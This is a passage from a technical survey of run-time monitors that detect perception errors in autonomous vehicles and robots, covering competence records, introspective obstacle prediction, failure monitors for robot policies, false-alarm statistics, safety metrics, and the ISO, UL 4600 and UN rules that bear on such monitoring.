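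Adding tests doesn't help if the sources aren't independent. In the Apollo system, three of the six pairs compare a sensor with the fused result, which is built from the sensors. If the camera and lidar both miss an object that the radar can't detect, the fused result will miss it too, and every test will pass. The three tests against the fused result can reveal a mistake in the fusion, but they add no new observations of the road.

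A better second source would fail for different reasons. For example, a monitor could look for lidar points that rise above the road in the car's lane and lie outside every box. Because it wouldn't classify the points, it could react to a deer without having been trained to recognize deer. But it would also react to spray, exhaust fumes and blowing leaves, which a trained lidar detector can learn to ignore.

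## Records of past performance and robots that decline a task

The monitors described so far start fresh on every drive. But a detector that mistakes a bicycle rack for a pedestrian one day will probably do so again the next, and a car could use a record of the first mistake to predict the second. The past-experience family of methods in the survey by Yatbaz and colleagues uses such records. Unlike stored activation patterns, these records are usually tied to a location.

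A record of past performance helps a robot judge its competence, the probability that it will complete a given task in a given place under given conditions. Confidence, by contrast, applies to a single detection. For example, a detector may give a pedestrian at a tunnel exit a score of 0.95 even though the record shows that glare makes it miss half the people there. A robot can also judge its competence before the detector runs, early enough to decline the task or choose another route.

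### Deciding from a record

Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, kept a record of how a pedestrian detector performed at each location along a route. Every correct detection counts as a success, and every missed pedestrian or false detection counts as a failure. The detector's true success rate at that location, θ, is unknown. The method starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely. After k successes in n observations, its belief about θ is

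Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

This distribution is centred near k/n and gets narrower as observations accumulate. The engineers choose a minimum acceptable success rate τ, and the detector counts as failing at a location if θ is below it. The robot declines to drive itself there if

P(θ ≤ τ) × cost of driving with a failing detector > P(θ > τ) × cost of a needless refusal

Suppose a needless refusal costs 1 and an accident costs 1,000,000. If one pass in 1,000 with a failing detector ends in an accident, each such pass costs 1,000 on average. The table shows the decisions for four invented records with τ at 0.6, a value Gurău and colleagues used. It also includes their cost ratios of 1 and 3 for comparison.

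| Record at this location | Probability that the detector is failing | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 3 | Cost ratio 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No observations | 60% | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| 7 successes in 10 | 30% | Drive | Decline | Decline |
| 9 successes in 10 | 3% | Drive | Drive | Decline |
| 13 successes in 13 | 0.08% | Drive | Drive | Drive |

Thirteen successes are enough even at the highest cost ratio, but only because τ is so low that a detector counts as adequate if it gets 61% of its observations right. If τ were 0.99, the robot would need 687 successes in a row before driving, or 919 observations if one of them was a failure. The calculation also assumes that observations are independent, but successive frames of the same pedestrian are not.

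Oddly, the robot in the first row declines to drive on a road where it has never met a pedestrian, because an empty street produces neither successes nor failures and so gives it no evidence.

### Sixty kilometres in Milton Keynes

Gurău and colleagues drove the same route in Milton Keynes, England, eight times over six months, covering 60 km and collecting 70,000 frames. Annotating so many images by hand was impractical, so their reference for the camera detector was a lidar detector, which the car needs only for building the record.

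The study compared two ways of looking up past performance. The first uses every observation within a set distance of the car's GPS position. The second finds earlier images that resemble the current one, so a night drive mainly uses records from other night drives. Only the first method works before the journey begins, because the second needs the current camera image.

The table shows results at equal costs for an older detector and for MS-CNN, a neural network. The fourth column is calculated from the published figures, which are treated as shares of all frames because they don't add up otherwise.

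| Detector | Lookup | Frames driven autonomously | Of those, frames with a detector error | Needless refusals, as a share of all frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older detector | Place | 7% | 21% | 51% |
| Older detector | Appearance | 41% | 30% | 28% |
| MS-CNN | Place | 17% | 41% | 40% |
| MS-CNN | Appearance | 33% | 43% | 31% |

Over the whole route, the older detector made an error in 43% of frames and MS-CNN in 51%. The frames the car chose to drive using the records were therefore easier than the route as a whole, but not by much, and the difference was smaller with MS-CNN. Tripling the penalty for driving with a failing detector mostly made the car drive less. With the older detector and lookup by appearance, it drove 24% of frames instead of 41%, and the error rate in those frames fell only from 30% to 26%.

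Some of these errors may not be real. Gurău and colleagues suspect that MS-CNN often found pedestrians that the lidar detector had missed, and these would count as false detections. For the older detector, lookup by appearance does seem better than lookup by place, because it led to fewer mistakes of both kinds when the researchers fixed the share of the route driven autonomously.

The decisions also changed far too often to be practical. In one setting with MS-CNN, the car switched between driving itself and declining to do so once per metre on average. Gurău and colleagues cite research showing that a person can take up to 15 seconds to resume control, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 200 metres in that time. A usable system would have to decide for whole stretches of road, which the researchers left for later work.

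### Retraining on local mistakes

A robot can also use its record to improve the detector. In *Wrong Today, Right Tomorrow* (Hawke, Gurău and colleagues, 2015), a scene filter checks each pedestrian detection against a 3D map. It rejects boxes that don't touch the ground or are the wrong size for a person at that distance. The rejected boxes go into a memory bank, and after each drive the detector trains on them as examples of background.

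Like any check that runs only on the detector's boxes, the filter can't find pedestrians the detector missed. And if it rejected a real person, such as someone standing on a flight of steps, the detector would learn to treat similar people as background. Hawke and colleagues therefore advise making the filter cautious about rejecting detections.

Three copies of one detector were trained on different unlabelled drives through Oxford, then tested on a North Oxford route in January. The copy trained on the same route in January improved most. The copy trained on that route in May improved less, and the copy trained in central Oxford in August didn't improve. A single detector trained on all the drives in order got better with the January data, then worse with the May and August data.

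### Road works, a new season and a new detector

These results suggest how long a record stays valid. Suppose a location has 13 successes in 13 observations when road works begin, and the detector starts mistaking the barriers for pedestrians. Lookup by place still returns the old record, so the car drives through without warning the first time. At a cost ratio of 1,000, a single recorded error makes the car decline on the next pass. At equal costs, it would decline only after nine errors in a row. In either case, the record changes only if something reports the errors, and a car without lidar has no reference for detecting them.

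Lookup by appearance may work better because the barriers change the view. If no earlier image matches, the car could treat the place as new and decline the task. But the matching method is designed to recognise places despite changes, so it may still match the unchanged buildings behind the barriers.

A new season changes many places at once. The Oxford results show that experience from May is less useful in January, even on the same road. The Milton Keynes test doesn't show what happens in a car's first winter, because Gurău and colleagues predicted each drive from the other seven, including later ones that a car in use would not yet have made.

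Replacing the detector makes the old record unreliable at every location, because the record describes the previous detector's successes and failures. Retraining on local mistakes has the same effect, because the retrained detector no longer makes some of the recorded errors. Engineers who have kept the images and the lidar reference can rebuild the record by running the new detector on them, but those who have kept only the counts have to drive the route again.

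### Learning which surfaces cause errors

A robot could learn what its mistakes look like instead of where they happened, and then recognise the same causes in a building it has never entered. Rabiee and Biswas (2019) did this in *IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance) for a wheeled robot that finds obstacles with a stereo camera. The system classifies the space within 10 centimetres of each point on the floor ahead as free or not, rather than outputting bounding boxes.

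During training, the robot also carried a Kinect, a depth sensor that measures distance with infrared light. Where the Kinect found an obstacle but the stereo system reported free space, the software labelled that patch of the image as a missed obstacle. Where the stereo system reported an obstacle but the Kinect found free space, it labelled the patch as a false obstacle. Where the two agreed, it labelled the patch as correctly detected obstacle or correctly detected free space. A drive of 1.4 km produced about 6 million labelled patches without human annotation. A neural network then learned to predict the label from the patch alone, so other robots can use the network without a depth sensor.

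Daftry and colleagues' drone monitor gave one score for the whole image. IVOA shows which part of the image is unreliable and whether to expect a missed obstacle or a false one. A planner could then steer around a doubtful patch of floor instead of stopping. The main causes of error were reflections and the dark edges at the bottom of walls.

The monitor also estimates its own uncertainty with 20 dropout passes. Excluding the 30% of patches with the highest estimated uncertainty raised its average accuracy over the four labels by 6 percentage points, to more than 96%. A robot would still have to cross or avoid the excluded patches.

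Rabiee and Biswas tested IVOA on recorded drives, so the results measure how well it predicted errors rather than how many collisions it prevented. The Kinect fails in strong sunlight, so the training data probably contain little sun glare. The same procedure worked with a different stereo method, but the researchers had to retrain the monitor.

### Choosing a path the robot can manage

*Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* uses this kind of monitor to choose routes. The robot's map is a network of places joined by path segments, each with a travel time and a probability of failure. Suppose a corridor takes 60 seconds, a detour takes 90, and recovering from a failure takes 300. If the corridor has a failure probability of 1%, its expected time is 60 + 0.01 × 300 = 63 seconds, and the robot takes it. If the probability rises to 20%, the expected time is 120 seconds,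 and the robot takes the detour.

Earlier planners learned these probabilities by counting failures, so a robot had to get stuck in a corridor before it could learn to avoid it. With introspection, a camera image of a glass wall can raise the estimate before anything goes wrong. The method updates the odds of failure, p/(1 − p), after each pass:

new odds = old odds × (odds predicted from the image ÷ odds assumed at the start)

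If the robot starts with an estimate of 1% and the prediction from the images is 20%, the estimate becomes 20% after one pass and 86% after a second pass with the same prediction. The formula treats the two passes as independent evidence, although the second may only show the same glass wall. A monitor that is wrong about a harmless corridor could therefore quickly make the robot avoid it.

The paper reports over 80% fewer navigation failures than the best earlier competence-aware planners without introspection. This is stronger evidence than prediction accuracy, because the robot acted on its estimates. The comparison comes from simulation, with further tests on a real robot, and the percentage alone doesn't show how often the robot still failed. The gain should be largest in new buildings, where a planner that only counts failures has no data yet.

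### Robots without a list of boxes

Many newer robot arms use a learned action policy, a neural network that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, directly into movements. Such a policy may never produce a list of objects, so a monitor has to detect when the task is going wrong, for example because a cloth is slipping from the gripper, instead of checking bounding boxes or counting missed objects.

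*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) compares monitors that use different evidence. SAFE, which shares only its name with Wilson and colleagues' novelty monitor, learns to recognise failures from the policy's internal activations. FIPER combines the novelty of the camera image with the policy's uncertainty, measured by how much repeatedly sampled actions differ. Both judge the situation before the arm moves, but neither predicts the result of the proposed movement.

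ReAP has two parts. A detector estimates from the current images whether the task is failing. A predictor uses the same images and the proposed movements to estimate the detector's internal description of the scene after those movements, then scores it for risk. The monitor raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Training needs only the outcome of each run. Frames from successful runs get a risk of 0, while the risk in failed runs rises steadily from 0 to 1, so nobody has to mark the moment of failure.

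Liu and colleagues tested the monitors on a two-armed robot in three tasks, with 40 runs per task. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs caught and the share of successful runs without an alarm. The timed score also gives more credit for earlier alarms, with half credit for an alarm halfway through a failed run. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 0.5 on both measures. Each cell gives the timed score, then balanced accuracy.

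| Task | Policy's success rate | ReAP | SAFE | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold cloth | 60% | 0.603 / 0.713 | 0.624 / 0.688 | 0.508 / 0.513 |
| Stack plates | 75% | 0.818 / 0.900 | 0.801 / 0.892 | 0.671 / 0.759 |
| Pick cubes | 50% | 0.718 / 0.800 | 0.572 / 0.681 | 0.668 / 0.800 |

ReAP clearly outperforms SAFE only on the cube task. On the plate task, about 10 of the 40 runs would have failed at a success rate of 75%. Detecting one more of those failures would raise balanced accuracy by 0.05, far more than the gap between ReAP and SAFE.

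The simulated tests were larger and give a better idea of how accurate the alarms are. At one threshold setting, ReAP detected 62 of 75 failures of the OpenVLA policy but also interrupted 21 of 75 successful runs. With the π0 policy, it detected 51 of 60 failures and raised only 3 false alarms in 90 successful runs.

On a data-centre processor, ReAP's detector took 9.7 milliseconds. The predictor added about 14 milliseconds to the 67 that the policy needed. FIPER took 225 milliseconds including the policy, because it samples many actions. SAFE added no measurable time. During the real-robot runs, the system recorded ReAP's alarms without stopping the arm, so the tests don't show whether an alarm would have left enough time to save the task.

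Because ReAP doesn't use the policy's activations, engineers can move it to a new policy without changing its design. When Liu and colleagues trained it on OpenVLA's runs and used it on π0, its timed score was 0.746, compared with 0.780 when trained on π0. When they trained it on π0 and used it on OpenVLA, it scored 0.629, compared with 0.701 when trained on OpenVLA. It did worse on new tasks, with a timed score of 0.568 on three simulated tasks left out of training, even though the researchers had set the thresholds using successful runs of those tasks.

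## What an alarm triggers and what false alarms cost

According to Ferreira and colleagues, most studies of monitors treat an alarm as a simple flag and don't examine what the system should do next. The real-robot tests of ReAP don't examine this either. The system's response determines whether an alarm prevents an accident and how serious the consequences of a false alarm are.

### From ignoring a sensor to stopping

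The table lists the main responses, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | What the vehicle needs to know | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one source | Which sensor or detector is wrong | The ignored source may be the only one that is right |
| Widen margins | Which object or region is doubtful | On a narrow street, no path may remain |
| Slow down | Only that something may be wrong | Delay for the vehicle and the traffic behind it |
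| Ask a driver or remote operator | Ideally, where the person should look | People need seconds to respond |
| Stop | Only that something may be wrong | Another vehicle may hit it, or it may block the road |

A monitor that flags whole frames supports only the last three. The labels used to train *TRIM* record that a miss occurred, but not where. They also don't distinguish an object with no box from one whose box is more than 3 metres off. A planner that receives such an alarm can't steer around the problem, so it has to be more careful everywhere.

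An alarm about one object allows a narrower response. If the detector can't determine whether an object is a car or a lorry, Ferreira and colleagues suggest passing the broader class "vehicle" to the planner. If the position of a box is uncertain, the planner can leave more room around it. But the monitor can't raise such an alarm for a pedestrian the detector missed, because there is no box to attach it to.

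A region can be doubtful even if it contains no bounding box, like the patches of floor that IVOA marks for wheeled robots. The vehicle could steer around such a region or examine it with a higher-resolution sensor. Ferreira and colleagues mention the second option for sensors that are too slow or use too much energy to run all the time.

### Half a second at 50 km/h

The vehicle has to complete its response in the distance that is left. From the moment an error becomes dangerous, a car that stops travels

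distance = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

The delay includes the time the monitor takes to raise the alarm and the time the brakes take to act. The table assumes a total delay of half a second and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.2 m | 5.8 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 6.9 m | 16.1 m | 23 m |
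| 100 km/h | 13.9 m | 64.3 m | 78 m |

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h would brake but still hit her at about 22 km/h. If an earlier, less certain alarm had already slowed it to 30 km/h, it would stop 10 metres short of her. Driving 100 metres at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes about 5 seconds longer, so slowing down is worthwhile even if many of the alarms turn out to be false.

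### How quickly drivers take over

A person can't usually respond within half a second. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews research on takeover time, the time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis of 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, and the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds, more than the 23 metres it needs to stop by itself.

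Some drivers take much longer than average to respond, so a car that allowed only the average time would give them too little. Liang and colleagues also calculate an average of 1.14 seconds for 1,143 cases reported by four manufacturers, perhaps because those drivers were already watching the road. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, a meta-analysis of 129 studies, finds that drivers respond sooner when the situation is urgent, when the warning includes a sound or vibration, and when they aren't holding a device or looking at something else.

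Drivers who take the wheel still need time to regain control of the car. In the experiment reported in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control, though regaining control took as long as 21.2 seconds. The two averages add up to about 7 seconds, in which a car going 50 km/h travels 97 metres. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites a study in which some drivers pressed the brake but could do nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites two studies that recommend stopping the car automatically, without asking the driver, in situations where drivers almost never regain stable control.

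Existing cars sometimes give far less warning than this. In the road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, one car asked the driver to take over an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and another did so 0.47 seconds before.

If the warning comes much earlier, drivers may mistake it for a false alarm and ignore it, as Liang and colleagues note. Drivers would probably also learn to ignore a monitor that often issues requests for help when the road looks clear. The car therefore has to start slowing down by itself, and the driver can at best help with what comes next.

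### Stopping in traffic and waiting for remote help

Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. A car following at the same speed and braking equally hard avoids a collision only if the gap, in seconds, is at least as long as its driver's reaction time. Braking more gently gives the driver behind more time, but the alarm then has to come earlier.

A stopped car can also become a hazard for everyone else. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic signals. According to the robotaxi company Waymo's own account, *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed responses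 added to the congestion.

These requests concerned dark traffic signals rather than suspected detector errors, but a monitor that calls for remote help could cause the same kind of backlog. If 500 cars each need 30 seconds of help once an hour, they keep about four operators busy on average. If fog or a power cut makes every car ask once every five minutes, they need 50 operators.

The connection can fail too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and warns that hundreds of robotaxis could stop in place in an earthquake, flood or fire. An analysis published by Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, points out that some of the cars that stopped during the outage blocked one another. Clearing them could require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each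 car separately.

### Why most alarms are false

How often a monitor triggers these responses needlessly depends on how common errors are, as well as on the monitor. If p is the share of frames with an error, R the monitor recall and F the false alarm rate, then

share of frames flagged = p × R + (1 − p) × F

share of alarms that are right = p × R ÷ share of frames flagged

In the *TRIM* tests by Yatbaz and colleagues, the detector made errors in 15.25% of frames (p). At 95% recall, the monitor also flagged 75.9% of the error-free frames, so it flagged 0.1525 × 0.95 + 0.8475 × 0.759 = 79% of all frames. The table shows how the results change at lower recall. Its last column applies the same recall and false alarm rates to a hypothetical detector that makes an error in only 1% of frames.

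| Monitor recall | False alarm rate | Frames flagged | Alarms that are right | The same, with errors in 1% of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75.9% | 79% | 18% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 68% | 20% | 1.4% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 55% | 22% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 23.9% | 28% | 27% | 2.1% |

A better detector makes its monitor's alarms less likely to be correct, unless the monitor also improves. If the detector makes errors in 1% of frames and the monitor flags 95% of those frames, the false alarm rate must be below 1% for at least half of the alarms to be correct.

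At the 95% setting, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. An alarm raises the probability of an error from 15% to 18%, while no alarm lowers it to 3.6%. A vehicle could drive cautiously by default and speed up only when the monitor raises no alarm, which would be about a fifth of the time.

Yatbaz and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold by weighing the harm from missed errors against the harm from false alarms. If 18% of alarms are right, responding is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 4.4 times as much harm after a correct alarm as it causes after a false one. But most missed objects are harmless. If only one miss in 100 is dangerous, the required ratio rises to about 540. Slowing down for a few seconds could still meet that condition, but an emergency stop in dense traffic might not.

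### What filtering over time can repair

A vehicle could wait for several alarms before it responds. Suppose it needs alarms in two of three successive frames, an error lasts for all three, and the monitor's mistakes are independent from frame to frame. At *TRIM*'s 50% setting, recall would stay at 50% while the false alarm rate fell from 23.9% to 14.4%.

False alarms tend to persist from frame to frame. Yatbaz and colleagues tested a version of *TRIM* that learned from eight frames spanning 3.5 seconds. At 95% recall, its false alarm rate was 77.4%, compared with 82.6% for one frame. By a rough calculation that assumes normally distributed scores, the rate would have been about 40% if the eight frames had provided independent evidence of a lasting error. It probably fell less because whatever confuses the monitor, such as a crowded street, is still there in the next frame.

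Waiting also uses up stopping distance. At *TRIM*'s two frames a second, three frames span one second, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. At ten frames a second, they span only 0.2 seconds, but the images are more alike, so the second and third add less evidence.

Filtering is more useful for preventing abrupt changes in behaviour. A car that holds a reduced speed for a few seconds after the last alarm won't brake and accelerate each time the monitor's score crosses the threshold. But a filter can't show where the missed object is or catch an error that the monitor never flags.

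### Measuring safety against availability

A monitor that stops the car permanently prevents almost every collision but makes the car useless. Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that keep these effects apart. They first define two scores for what happens after each detector output. The safety return adds up how safe the following moments are, and the mission return adds up the vehicle's progress. The measures are averages over all test inputs:

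Safety Gain = average of (safety return with the monitor − safety return without it)

Residual Hazard = average of (safety return with a perfect detector − safety return with the monitor)

Availability Cost = average of (mission return without the monitor − mission return with it)

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard always add up to the hazard of the unmonitored detector, so a monitor can only raise Safety Gain by lowering Residual Hazard by the same amount.

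In the simplest scoring, the safety return is 0 for an error without an alarm and 1 otherwise, and the mission return is 0 for a false alarm and 1 otherwise. Suppose a detector makes errors in 20 of 100 frames, and its monitor catches 15 of them and raises 8 false alarms. The average safety return rises from 0.80 to 0.95, so the Safety Gain is 0.15 and the Residual Hazard is 0.05. The false alarms give an Availability Cost of 0.08. Under the same scoring, *TRIM* at 95% recall would have a Safety Gain of 0.145, a Residual Hazard of 0.008 and an Availability Cost of 0.643.

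Scoring by frames can be very misleading, as Guérin and colleagues showed in the CARLA simulator. A car drove along a street until a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars. The monitor checked the contrast of the image and looked for boxes that appeared implausibly suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and image noise, and scored the same monitor in two ways:

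| What counts | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor removes three quarters of the hazard with little downside by the first method, but by the second it prevents only half of the collisions and cuts driving time by 80%, because a single false alarm early in a run loses all the frames that follow. Only about eight runs (about 15%) ended in a collision without the monitor, so the share prevented is uncertain. The simulated car also stopped instantly, so the test doesn't count collisions that a late alarm would fail to prevent.

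False alarms can also reduce safety directly. In another test, a drone had to choose an emergency landing area, and the monitor rejected areas that seemed to contain roads or buildings. If it rejected them all, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The Safety Gain was 0.805 when the researchers scored each candidate area, but only 0.108 when they scored the place where the drone would land. By rejecting a safe area, the monitor could leave the drone with nowhere better to land.

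### A monitor made of readable rules

Salvi and colleagues applied the three measures to a monitor whose rules people can read. The monitor groups driving conditions, such as weather, time of day, brightness and contrast, around typical examples and learns whether the detector is reliable in each group. The rules are fuzzy, so an image can belong to a group to some degree. From 6,127 Berkeley Deep Drive images, the monitor learned ten groups and marked the detector as unreliable in two, one of which was dark city streets on clear nights.

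The researchers excluded those two groups from the conditions in which the car may drive, then tested the monitor on the remaining images. They compared it with three standard classifiers and a random monitor, first counting any missed object as an error, then counting only hazardous misses in the region ahead. Each cell gives Safety Gain, Residual Hazard and Availability Cost.

| Monitor | Any missed object | Hazardous misses |
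|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 / 0.194 / 0.236 | 0.0015 / 0.0023 / 0.431 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 / 0.290 / 0.208 | 0.0022 / 0.0035 / 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.193 / 0.221 / 0.206 | 0.0011 / 0.0038 / 0.396 |
| Neural network | 0.033 / 0.442 / 0.050 | 0.0048 / 0.0009 / 0.769 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0.018 / 0.397 / 0.014 | 0 / 0.0050 / 0.032 |

The fuzzy monitor has the lowest Availability Cost in both tests, but also the lowest Safety Gain. It caught about 4% of the frames with a missed object and none of the hazardous misses, though there were only about a dozen of those. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored almost the same. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says the fuzzy monitor increases safety more than the other monitors do.

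Salvi and colleagues attribute the low gain to the restricted driving conditions, which leave a monitor little to improve. This is plausible for hazardous misses, but in the first test the detector still missed an object in about 41% of the frames, so a monitor had plenty left to catch. The comparison between monitors is also unreliable, because Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor of the same detector, yet in the first test the totals range from 0.396 to 0.475.

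### From monitor to remote operator

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture that connects two monitors to a series of responses. Several neural networks, using different sensors, each list the objects they detect. A function monitor compares the lists, but only within a "Safe Zone" around the car that depends on its speed, steering angle and braking distance. This avoids alarms about distant objects that don't affect the car. If the objects' classes, distances or sizes differ between lists by more than a hazard analysis allows, the system excludes the network that disagrees with the majority and combines the results of the others.

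An anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data. If it doesn't, the system switches to a simpler detector without neural networks, which groups lidar points into clusters and fits shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. This detector may not recognise a person lying on the road as a pedestrian, because it looks for cylinders, but it should still find a cluster of points to avoid. After the switch, the car can continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

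The car sends problems it can't solve to a remote control centre. An operator there sees the live camera and lidar data and can change the driving mode, trigger an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it. The car resumes responsibility only when the operator confirms the problem is over. Every alarm also starts a recording, which engineers can use to retrain the networks.

Aslam and colleagues tested the monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In one trial, they put a box with a poster of a car in the road. The camera network classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar network assigned it no class. When the box entered the Safe Zone, the function monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. With only two networks there was no majority, so the system couldn't have excluded the one that was wrong.

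In the other test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car stopped. After the researchers retrained the detector on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. This shows that the system learned from that scene, but not that it would recognise other people lying on other roads.

The tests were demonstrations and produced no recall or false alarm rate. The researchers tested each monitor separately and haven't yet validated the switch to the simpler detector, so both tests ended in the most severe response, an emergency stop. They plan to test the complete system on public roads.

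## What safety standards and regulators require of run-time monitoring

Suppose a car is driving towards a low sun. Its camera, lidar and computer all work as designed, but glare washes out part of the image and the detector misses a pedestrian. Four published standards are relevant to this failure. Standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an approval authority makes them binding, so a carmaker may not have to do what they recommend.

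### One missed pedestrian and four standards

ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers harm from a system that works as designed but not well enough. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to components that use AI. The table shows which standard applies to each cause of a missed detection.

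| Why the detector missed the pedestrian | Standard |
|---|---|
| A loose cable cut off the camera image | ISO 26262 |
| A programming error distorted the image before it reached the network | ISO 26262 |
| Low sun washed out the image, with all hardware healthy | ISO 21448 |
| The training images contained too few pedestrians in low sun | ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 21448 |

UL 4600, a US standard for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, covers all four rows. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument must address every cause.

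ISO 26262 is the most specific about run-time checks. It requires safety mechanisms that detect faults and bring the vehicle to a safe state in time, and it grades them by the share of faults they catch, with thresholds of 60%, 90% and 99% for low, medium and high. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) lists the checks the standard gives for sensors, which include comparing redundant inputs and testing whether a value is plausible. These resemble the consistency checks that researchers use on detectors, but they target sensor faults, such as readings that are out of range, offset, stuck or oscillating. A detector that misses a pedestrian but returns an otherwise normal-looking list may show none of these faults.

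ISO 26262 rates hazards by severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how easily someone can prevent the harm). Low combinations are rated QM (quality management), meaning that ordinary quality processes are enough. Even a life-threatening hazard is rated QM if exposure is very low and drivers can normally control it. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, warn that some engineers ignore components with this rating altogether. These components still need attention under ISO 21448, because a hazard that could injure someone and isn't always controllable calls for a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

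Engineers at the chip company Qualcomm give the example of a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. The hazard is that the perception software wrongly decides a road is suitable. This hazard was rated QM under ISO 26262 because the driver remains responsible, but it needed further measures under ISO 21448. The engineers recommend diverse sensing to confirm that the car is where the feature may operate, though ISO 21448 lets companies choose the remedy. A company could instead improve the camera, restrict the feature in low sun, or hand control to the driver.

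### Simple monitors for complex components

ISO/PAS 8800 covers errors and insufficient outputs of AI elements in vehicles. Skoglund and colleagues explain that it applies to the AI system and the trained network inside it, while ISO 26262 still applies to the whole vehicle function and to any ordinary software that prepares the network's input. Engineers derive the network's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and have to revise the requirements if the network can't meet them. Skoglund and colleagues add that checks during use must confirm that engineers' assumptions about the training data remain true on the road.

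They also describe a common design, the safety cage, in which a simple monitor without AI blocks a complex component's output when that output leaves a safe range. Their example is a neural network that estimates a car battery's charge. The monitor measures voltage and temperature, so it can prevent dangerous overheating without measuring the true charge. Engineers can then place the strictest requirements on the monitor, which is far easier to verify than the network.

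In this design, as Skoglund and colleagues point out, the complex component still has to meet some of the safety requirements unless the monitor can intervene in every type of failure that component can have. None of the monitors for missed objects described so far comes close to meeting this condition, so a carmaker that adds one still has to show that the detector itself is good enough.

UL 4600 doesn't prescribe a monitor either, but it calls for companies to keep checking the safety case after release with safety performance indicators. Each indicator sets a limit on a measurement tied to a claim in the safety case. For example, a safety case might claim that the detector loses a visible pedestrian for more than half a second no more than once in 10,000 hours. A higher rate in use would show that the claim is false. A monitor's alarms could help engineers find these cases in recorded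 drives, but the alarms alone can't give the rate because the monitor also misses errors. An indicator calculated after a drive also can't make the car stop for a pedestrian during it.

### The UN rules on automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum of governments approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Countries adopted the same text under two treaties. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (AFP, in The Korea Herald) explains that countries in the 1958 agreement accept one another's vehicle approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

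The rules weren't yet binding in early October 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified countries of the draft regulation, number 185, on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement, meaning at least 13, object within six months. Officials expect it to enter into force in January 2027.

The January draft, described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), requires the system to "detect and respond to objects and events" relevant to driving. A car that misses a pedestrian in low sun can therefore break the rule whether or not it notices the miss. The draft mandates no particular technology and sets no numerical performance limits, so it specifies no minimum recall or maximum false alarm rate for a monitor. Approval depends mainly on the manufacturer's safety case, safety management and reporting after release.

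Paragraph 6.1.4.2 comes closest to addressing introspection. It concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities", which may include detector errors that occur when the hardware is working properly. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which summarizes a proposal for official guidance, the three words cover any failure in the system's capability to drive within its permitted conditions. On a broad reading, this includes failing to detect a pedestrian.

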